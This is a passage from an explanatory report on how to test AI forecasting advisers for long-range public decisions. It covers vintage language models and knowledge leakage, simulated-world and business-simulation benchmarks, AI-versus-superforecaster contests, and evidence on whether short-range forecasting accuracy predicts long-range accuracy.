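The result didn't hold when the models trained on companies from around the world. In that case, the later versions were slightly better at forecasting American returns. The finding is also unlikely to apply to an adviser that has read about the floods of the 1980s, because a language model can learn the answer itself, while a model trained on numbers learns patterns that can go out of date. But the finding does mean that subtracting a standard amount from the score can't fix a leaky test.

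### Language models trained only on old text

The most direct way to keep knowledge of later events out of a model is to train it only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers call the result a vintage model. The largest yet announced seems to be talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller one, TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. A team of economic historians built the Ranke-4B family, also smaller than talkie, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists the sizes and dates of the Ranke-4B models.

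| Model | Parameters | Training text | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

To build talkie, Levine and colleagues gathered English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, whose American copyright has expired. These were originally on paper, so software had to transcribe them. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the model is not supposed to know.

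A filter then removed documents with anachronistic phrases, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. At that stage it could only continue text, so they had to teach it to answer questions without showing it modern conversations. They made examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They also used current Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this gives talkie some modern habits. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its example answers could use only words from the historical source and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

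### What talkie's surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues have made one early attempt to study how talkie anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising each was to the model. Surprise here has an exact meaning:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

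A text gets a low surprise score if the model assigns it a high probability. The average score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff with their own list of 2,344 events, whereas an ordinary modern model's scores stayed roughly flat.

This is good evidence that the models' training text mostly stopped at the intended date, but much weaker evidence about forecasting, because the measure covers every word in the description and not just the event. A sentence about the first Moon landing contains Neil Armstrong's name, which nobody in 1930 could have guessed, so it would score as surprising even for a model that gave a landing by 1970 a 90% chance. Words invented later also raise the surprise score. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that talkie forecasts the 2000s as well as the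 1960s.

The curve also can't be compared with a base rate or turned into a Brier score. A better test would give the model two descriptions that differ only in the outcome, such as "the bill passed" and "the bill failed", and compare the probabilities it assigns them. Better still, testers could ask the model for a probability and score it. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, on the history website Active History, adds that Levine and colleagues haven't published enough for others to repeat the experiment.

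Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they would develop tests of how forecasts improve with model size and worsen as they extend further ahead. No one seems to have published scored long-range forecasts from a vintage language model since then. Later work has focused on whether these models' output is free of information from after their cutoffs and reads like the writing of their time.

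### Leaks in the old models

Vintage models can also contain some information from after their cutoff dates. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The current version includes some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured the problem by asking each model to explain events from after its cutoff. The question-answering version of talkie gave correct information on 0.9% of 1,025 such events, and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM did so on 0.6% of 1,168. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that can list every volume of a long-running series under the year the series began.

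These small percentages probably understate the leakage. By the same standard, talkie could explain only 53% of the events from before its cutoff, which it was supposed to learn, and TypewriterLM about 20%. Models that miss so many of these events will also fail to repeat much of what leaked. A few leaks can also affect many forecasts. A model with even a vague trace of a divided Germany has an advantage on questions about European borders, trade and armies for decades after 1945.

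### Why a weak old model says little about a strong new one

The council could learn little about its own adviser from even a perfectly clean result with talkie, because talkie is a far weaker model. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 50% on a test of everyday common sense, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66%. Part of that gap comes from the modern wording of the questions, since talkie came within two points of Qwen3-4B when the researchers rewrote them in an older style. But Qwen3-4B is itself tiny by current standards.

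The supply of old text limits how far this can improve. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

The scoring method also affects how well a vintage model does. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions whose answers must fit a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. Among openly available models, talkie came first when scored on how much probability it gave to authentic answers. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did much better than those trained only on old text. A council needs an adviser that can write a plan, and a good score on a probability measure like surprise may not show that a model can do this well.

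If talkie can predict anything about 1960, then useful long-range forecasting is possible even for a weak model, and a stronger one might do better. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause may be talkie's small size and the badly transcribed books it was trained on. The most useful test would compare vintage models of increasing size to show whether forecasts 30 years ahead improve as models get stronger or stay poor.

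Models with later cutoffs may suit the council better. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to keep later knowledge out of forecasting tests. The 1999 version could be tested on questions whose answers emerged up to 27 years later, and its training text comes from a world much closer to ours than the world of 1930. But like talkie, these models are small.

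### Why past cases test forecasts better than decisions

Suppose someone does build a strong, clean model of 1975, and it advises the other estuary city to raise its embankments. The city actually built a barrier. Testers can score the model's forecasts of sea level and construction costs, but not its recommendation, because no one saw how higher embankments would have worked there. If they mark the model down for disagreeing with the city, they assume the city was right. Results from similar cities that chose embankments can't settle the question, because those cities may have had less money or calmer seas.

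Finance is an unusual exception because records show what both shares and safe assets earned each month, and a small investor's choice barely affects either. No comparable record exists for sea walls that cities decided not to build. Chen and colleagues could therefore test investment decisions as well as forecasts. They fed the one-month forecasts into a fixed rule for dividing money between shares and safe assets. For the typical model, the leaky forecasts left an American investor worse off by the equivalent of 1.77 percentage points of return a year.

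### Simulated worlds that can run more than once

A simulation can supply the missing record, because a tester can save a simulated world, try one option, then go back and try the other. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 24 language models. Its program runs a simulated world to a certain point and writes a report on the world's state and history. The models read the report and forecast what happens next. The program then reruns the world from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random events, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

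In real life nobody knows an event's true probability, so a single Brier score mixes the forecaster's error with luck. These replays let us separate the two, which no real record can do. If something happens in 450 of 1,000 replays, its true probability is about 45%, give or take a point or two, and a forecast of 60% has a squared error of (0.60 − 0.45)², or 0.0225, whatever happens in any one replay. Rare events also become easy to study, because the program can count them.

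Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete; and Starsim, a model of how diseases spread. In the table, rare events are those with a true probability of 5% or less, and other events have a true probability between 5% and 95%.

| World | What the models forecast | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
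| Micropolis | Other events | Base rate from other cities | 17 of 24 |
| | Rare events | Base rate from other cities | 16 of 24 |
| | Quantities | Changes seen in other cities | 11 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Other events | Base rate from other games | 0 of 24 |
| | Rare events | Base rate from other games | 9 of 24 |
| | Quantities | Changes seen in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim | Infections without a vaccine | Changes seen in other regions | 19 of 24 |
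| | Infections without a vaccine | Standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
| | Infections with a vaccine | A forecast that ignores the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

FreeCiv has the longest and most complicated histories of the three, and the models did badly there. On the 750 questions about events that weren't rare, the best model's average squared error was 0.103, worse than the 0.074 for the base rate. Those figures correspond to typical misses of about 32 and 27 percentage points. The models' forecasts varied little with the true probabilities.

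The base rate had an advantage, though, because it came from how the other games developed after the pause, which the models had no access to. The models also had only a written report, while the replays used the complete state of the game. The researchers chose the lowest level of reasoning wherever they could control it, so the same models might do better at a higher level. The result is still useful to the council, because it suggests giving an adviser the records of comparable projects rather than expecting it to work out the base rate from a description of one estuary.

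### What went wrong in the simulated forecasts

In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts were often too low for quantities that usually grew during the game. Each forecast was a range that included a 75th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues point out that the ranges may have been too narrow, in the wrong place or both. Widening them would therefore only partly fix the problem.

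With rare events, the models erred in the other direction. In Micropolis, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Part of this error comes from the test itself, because the researchers chose questions with low true probabilities, which left an uncertain forecaster far more room to guess too high than too low. Still, the result is a reason not to make every forecast from an adviser more pessimistic, since an adviser could easily underestimate the cost of a barrier and overestimate the chance of a flood.

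The models also struggled to update their forecasts. Lee and colleagues told them one true fact about what happened after the pause in FreeCiv and asked for new forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 86% to 94% of cases. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

The vaccination test comes closest to real advice because it involves an action. The researchers added a sentence to the report saying that on day 21, 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. That is encouraging, but the baseline is very easy to beat, since anyone who knows what a vaccine does will lower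 the forecast. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the textbook equations, which used only the information in the report. When a good simple model exists, an AI adviser should probably run it rather than rely on its own judgement.

### Back Bay Battery and the choice of goal

ForecastBench-Sim tests forecasting, so a model can do well on it without making a decision. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models make decisions in Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player manages a battery company for eight years. An established type of battery brings in 80% of revenue at first, but its sales will decline, and a new type needs years of research before it sells well. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Spending too little on the new battery leaves the company without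 a viable replacement for the old one, and spending too much too early can bankrupt it.

The simulation is well known, so leakage was a danger here too. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed advice that matched public teaching materials. The researchers then renamed the company, the batteries and the customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models gave useful advice about the renamed game. Disguising the council's 1975 city in the same way would hide its name, but an adviser could still recognise the oil prices and interest rates of the time.

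The score combined total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year, with equal weights. The best models from early 2025, led by o3-mini, beat the average score of 249 business students. Newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both those earlier models and the student average. GPT-5 and some others earned high profits from the old battery but neglected the new one, which was disguised in the simulation under the name QSC. In one run GPT-5 decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times".

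Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in handling long-term uncertainty. They may be right, but their conclusion also depends on their choice of goal. The models' instructions didn't say whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the second wins 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, the first wins 0.69 to 0.59. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, and the council should make its own openly before it tests any adviser.

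The wording of the task also mattered. When Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new battery, GPT-5 improved slightly. Models like o3-mini, which had done best with open instructions, spent so much on the new battery that they were fired in the simulation for making losses. A council that tests an adviser with only one prompt could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

The comparison with students is rough, because they had taken a course on this problem and played in their own time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models have the same weakness. The simulation was designed to teach that companies should invest in new technology before they need it. That is often good advice, but a model that always follows it will score well here and do badly wherever the new technology fails.

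### What carries over to a real city

Some evidence suggests that models make similar errors in simulations and in real life. Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states, using records from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, the same kind of mistake as in FreeCiv. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to rank highly on two of three public leaderboards for forecasting real events. But more capable models do better at most things, and once Lee and colleagues allowed for general ability, the remaining link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

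The main weakness of a simulation is that it contains only what its programmers put in. An adviser tested in a world with the energy models' price floors would have scored worse for recommending solar power, even though that advice was right in the real world. A simulation of sea defences could similarly leave out the possibility that insurers stop covering the district. Lee and colleagues also suggest using simulated worlds to train forecasters, who could then practise without waiting for real outcomes, but they note that nobody has yet tested whether the skills carry over to real forecasting. Any world used for training would also no longer be a fair test.

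Even so, the council could learn a lot from a few hundred simulated estuaries. Suppose building the barrier now in one of them costs an average of 6.9 billion, including flood damage, over 1,000 replays, and waiting costs 6.2 billion with the same storms. An adviser that recommends building has cost the city 0.7 billion. The council can average this loss over all the estuaries and compare it with the result of a simple rule such as "always wait". It should vary the rules of the simulation between estuaries and keep some of them hidden, so that the adviser can't do well by learning how one program works. An adviser that loses to the simple rule in these easy conditions hasn't earned the council's trust with a real estuary. Even if it wins, it still has to show that it can cope with events the simulations didn't include.

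Simulations can also help the council adjust the adviser's estimates. Suppose the adviser gives a 75% chance that the barrier will cost no more than 6.5 billion. If costs in the simulated estuaries exceed the adviser's 75% estimates 56% of the time, as outcomes did in FreeCiv, the council should treat 6.5 billion as roughly the middle of the range and budget for more.

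## Whether a good short-range record predicts long-range accuracy

Simulated estuaries leave out whatever their programmers didn't think of, so the council will also want to test its adviser on real events. It could ask the adviser for several hundred forecasts about the next three months and score them before the next budget. The best AI systems now do about as well on such questions as the best human forecasters. Researchers know much less about whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, because hardly anyone has scored the same people's forecasts over both five years and 25.

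### How good AI forecasters are over weeks and months

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI systems and a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from the superforecasters in the contest. ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. A program writes "dataset questions" from records such as share prices and interest rates. "Market questions" come from prediction sites, where a crowd has already put a probability on the answer. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters'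 median forecast on market questions.

Parity here means only that the data show no clear difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The company's own teams discuss and revise their forecasts. The AI systems also answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time.

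In the spring, Good Judgment's best evidence was the superforecasters' lead over AI systems on market questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 in April and the nearest AI system 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.039 and 0.059. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by 11 August the order had reversed, with Cassi on 76.6 and the superforecasters on 75.6. The superforecasters had lost almost five points without changing their forecasts, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had got harder. Their market score also rests on just 57 questions from one day. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human forecasts, but the superforecasters would still not work in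 teams unless the design also changes.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a more recent contest, with fresh human forecasts, between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the 2026 contest.

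*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems equal human forecasters. Still, the contest results are consistent enough for the council to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to excellent human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions.

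### What a good score on market questions contains

ForecastBench shows its competitors the market price for each market question, and some of them repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus therefore tested whether the competitors had improved on the price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that those two can fairly be judged separately because others had singled them out before the analysis, and on that basis both probably did improve on the price.

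The institute also ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. With it, they typically scored 68.1. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

This matters for a flood barrier because no market has priced the sea level in 2076. Competitors with search tools would probably do better than 51.5 without a market price, but the leaderboard can't show how much better because it gives them the price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. One of the system's forecasts came with the explanation that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The council should test its adviser on questions that no market covers, or at least block access to the prices.

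Advice also depends on conditional forecasts, where AI systems seem to be weaker. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested models about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, although a proper measurement was some months away.

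ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but few of its questions had resolved by April, and most of those had short horizons. Its scores therefore provide almost no evidence about long-range accuracy.

### How many forecasts it takes to recognise skill

Even a short-range test needs many questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model of forecasting contests to show that 100 questions are too few to identify the most accurate forecasters reliably.

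Suppose two advisers forecast 100 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 50%. One adviser's probabilities are typically off by 5 percentage points and the other's by 10. The less accurate adviser will still get the better Brier score about one time in four, because luck in the outcomes can outweigh the difference in skill. With 400 events, this happens about one time in eleven.

The council can easily collect 400 short-range forecasts from an AI system, which would take a human team months to produce. That is enough to measure the system's short-range skill quite precisely, but the precision doesn't make the result relevant to its forecasts for 2076.

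### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022

The best direct evidence on human forecasters comes from the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely it was that each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

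The researchers counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their career or, in 1997, if they had written about it. The others were also well-educated professionals. The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons. The last column gives the score from using the overall frequency of change as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

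| Topic | Experts | Others | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was 40% lower than the others'. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' lead came from discrimination, meaning they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases, compared with 37 of 83 for the others. On borders, expertise made no significant difference.

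The five-year scores barely showed this. On nuclear weapons the experts scored 0.02 and the others 0.03, about what anyone could have scored by predicting no change. Only one event, Pakistan's 1998 test, had happened early enough to count, and it applied to the 1997 forecasts. Someone choosing advisers after five years would have had almost no evidence to use, and could have missed a real difference in skill that became clear later.

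The study compares experts with other people, so it shows that knowledge of a subject can stay useful for 25 years. It does not show whether the individuals with the best five-year scores were also the best at 25 years, which is closer to what the council wants to know.

### How fast accuracy declined

Tetlock and colleagues found that error grew roughly 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as the forecast horizon lengthened. The Brier score rose by about 0.005 per extra year on borders and 0.002 on nuclear weapons, which adds up to 0.10 and 0.04 between 5 and 25 years. Because of rounding alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7.

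Some of this growth is unrelated to skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in five. As an event's frequency rises towards 50%, even a perfectly calibrated base rate gets a worse Brier score. Nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change by 2022, so forecasting that base rate for every question would have scored 0.17. The forecasters' 25-year score of 0.15 was only slightly better.

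*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three political scientists' commentaries on the study, uses a measure that avoids this problem. It is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Between the five-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while the other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Accuracy therefore declined faster on borders, even after allowing for the base rate, but forecasters could still tell likely changes from unlikely ones at 25 years.

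### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators, suggests that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs technology, money and a political motive, and experts can check for each. Borders change in many different ways, and knowing about secession in Canada helps little in predicting it in Ethiopia. Treisman expects expertise to matter most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody already knows them. He adds that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long range than the short. Sea level may be similar, because weather affects a one-year average much more than a five-year average.

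Etel Solingen thinks the non-experts went wrong by applying a simple theory, that any threatened state that can build a bomb will build one. The average forecasts mostly fit this explanation. Non-experts gave higher 25-year probabilities than experts to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, none of which declared a bomb. They gave 51–54% to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all did, while experts gave 71–75%. An AI adviser could make a similar mistake by applying one textbook theory to every coast.

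Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, puts more weight on technical knowledge, because newspaper readers lack the knowledge needed to forecast about centrifuges but need less of it for border disputes. Poast also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO grew instead, so Poast considers the forecast "actually quite accurate". That is too generous, because a forecast is untested if its condition is never met. But Poast is right that a decision-maker needs to know what would raise or lower a risk, and Tetlock and colleagues accept this in their reply.

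### How much weight the 25-year study can bear

The samples were small, with only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance of showing some skill. They describe the evidence as a "proof-of-concept", and sceptics can reply that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

There were also very few events. The five positive outcomes on nuclear weapons came from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years' lists. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so the outcomes for those two countries weren't independent either. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate evidence, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is.

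The measured value of expertise depends heavily on which questions are asked. Experts gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, but it did not acquire them. Tetlock and colleagues say that if every nuclear question had been as hard as Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

The answer scale was also crude. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round anything below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding barely affects Brier scores, but it means the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, the kind of distinction a flood defence depends on.

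A single rare event could also have reversed a ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, and the experts got better scores over 10 and 25 years. If someone had by 2007, the experts' average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. For the next century the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record didn't help anyone choose between long-range forecasts.

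### Simple statistical models at 10, 25 and 50 years

Economic records go back far enough to test many more long-range forecasts, provided the forecasts come from a formula. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple models on ten economic quantities, including growth, inflation and interest rates. They used 136 national series, most about 150 years long. For each series, they fitted the models to an early stretch of data, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward a year and did it again.

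Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The table shows how often the range did contain it for the typical series, and the brackets give the spread across the middle half of the series. The first model, AR(1), predicts that a quantity will drift back towards its historical average, while the other, a random walk, predicts that it will stay where it is.

| Model | Used for | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
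|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Growth, inflation, population, share returns | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Random walk | Interest rates, exchange rates, investment | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Both models are reasonably well calibrated at 10 years and tolerably so at 25. Lunsford and West concluded in the 2024 version of the paper that no model is well calibrated at 50 years. The typical figures of 54% and 78% don't show how much the series vary. In some, the range contained the outcome less than a third of the time, while in others it nearly always did. Someone planning for one country can't know which kind of series they have.

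A test at ten years wouldn't have shown which models would fail later. One model always forecast the historical average for growth, inflation and similar quantities, but set the width of its range from slow movements in the data. Its ranges contained 64% of outcomes at ten years, close to the target of 68%, but 58% at 25 years and 49% at 50.

Good calibration can also require ranges too wide to be much use. For interest rates and similar quantities 50 years ahead, the random walk's ranges were typically 12 times as wide as those of the model with the narrowest ranges. An adviser that estimated the cost of a barrier at between 1 and 20 billion might be perfectly calibrated and still not help the council.

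The models may have failed at 50 years because they are poor at that range or because the twentieth century was unusual. It is hard to tell which, because each series has room for only two separate 50-year periods after the first 48 years of data, and wars and depressions hit many of the countries at once. Either way, nobody has shown that even simple economic forecasts are well calibrated over the life of a sea wall.

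### A tournament about the far future

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried to find out which people who disagree about the far future make better short-range forecasts. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments.

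By 2025, outcomes were available for 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about any of the long-range risks. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so the results couldn't favour either group, though their errors on particular subjects are more informative.

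| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| AI does as well as it did on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | It did |
| AI does as well as it did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | It did |
| AI does as well as it did on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | It did |
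| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ removed directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. An overall score averages these errors, so the council should score its adviser separately on construction, climate and economics.

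Superforecasters expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, which is some reason to doubt their picture of the next few decades. This doesn't settle whether the pessimists are right about AI risk, because the risk also depends on whether people can control very capable systems, and none of these AI questions tested that. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. When two camps expect much the same over the next three years, the events of those years can't show which is right about 2100.

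Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and in Tetlock and colleagues' study, combining forecasts also helped most at 25 years. The council could combine forecasts from several AI advisers in the same way, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

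### When a short record is informative

These studies suggest that a short record is most useful when the same causes drive both short-range and long-range outcomes. Nuclear experts could use their knowledge of weapons programmes at every horizon. In the existential-risk tournament, by contrast, forecasts of hydrogen prices had little to do with whether humanity would survive the century. A council testing its adviser should therefore ask about flood defences due for completion this year, bids on current harbour contracts and next year's tide-gauge readings. Accurate election forecasts would show general competence but give little evidence that the adviser understands estuaries.

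A short-range record also predicts long-range accuracy better when the quantity changes slowly, because early changes are then more informative about later ones. But slow change makes the early test easier too. Almost anyone can forecast next year's sea level to within a few centimetres by repeating this year's, so the adviser's score is evidence of skill only if it beats forecasts that assume no change or a simple trend.

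A record also loses its value if the system starts to behave differently, often called a change of regime. For example, the adviser expects the sea to rise at least 10 centimetres in about 15 years and at least 50 in about 50 years. If it rises 10 centimetres in the first 15 years and continues at that rate, the total after 50 years will be only about 33. The 50-centimetre claim therefore depends on the rise speeding up after the first check, unless the early rise is well above 10 centimetres. The adviser could be right in 2041 and wrong in 2076, and only its account of melting ice can help the council judge that risk.

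The earlier rule for adjusting an adviser's probability towards the base rate used k for how much the judge trusts the adviser. The council should set k separately for each claim. Hundreds of good short-range construction forecasts would justify a higher k for claims about the barrier's cost in 2036, but hardly any change to k for claims about whether the district will be better off in 2076.

### Whether rapid AI progress makes old records useless

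Rapid progress in AI could itself change the conditions under which a forecaster's record was earned. On this argument, AI will transform the economy well before 2076, so neither the record nor the data behind it will apply afterward.

There is good evidence that AI progress is fast, and faster than forecasters expect. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, was slightly too cautious. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would reach parity in November 2026. The institute reported parity in July, which was well within the projection's margin of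 error. Alexander also mentions some experts who see nothing unusual about forecasts of AI.

Some old relationships may still hold. Lunsford and West's forecasts covered the Depression, the Second World War and the spread of computers, and the better models stayed fairly well calibrated for up to 25 years. Their ranges were wide because they came from turbulent data. AI would have to cause a bigger upheaval than these events to make such ranges useless over 25 years, but it might. The data also come mostly from countries that are rich today, so they may understate how badly things can go. Upheaval is much more likely to push outcomes outside an adviser's ranges if those ranges are narrow.

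The effect would also differ from claim to claim. AI can't change how water expands as it warms, although it could change how much carbon dioxide people emit, which matters more for 2076 than for 2041. AI is more likely to upset the estimate of construction costs. At a discount rate of 1.5%, and ignoring flood damage, waiting 15 years becomes cheaper than building now if the barrier's cost then is below about 6.25 billion, only 11% less than the expected 7 billion. Robots and AI engineers could plausibly save that much by 2041, but a shortage of skilled workers or steel could push the cost up.

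The council can ask the adviser to forecast the later cost twice, first assuming that AI greatly reduces the labour needed for construction and then assuming that it changes little. If building now is better in both cases, the council doesn't have to predict the future of AI. If the better choice depends on the assumption, the council can't settle the question using the adviser's record on this year's harbour contracts, because people still do most of the building under those contracts.

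## Early measures as substitutes for final outcomes in medicine

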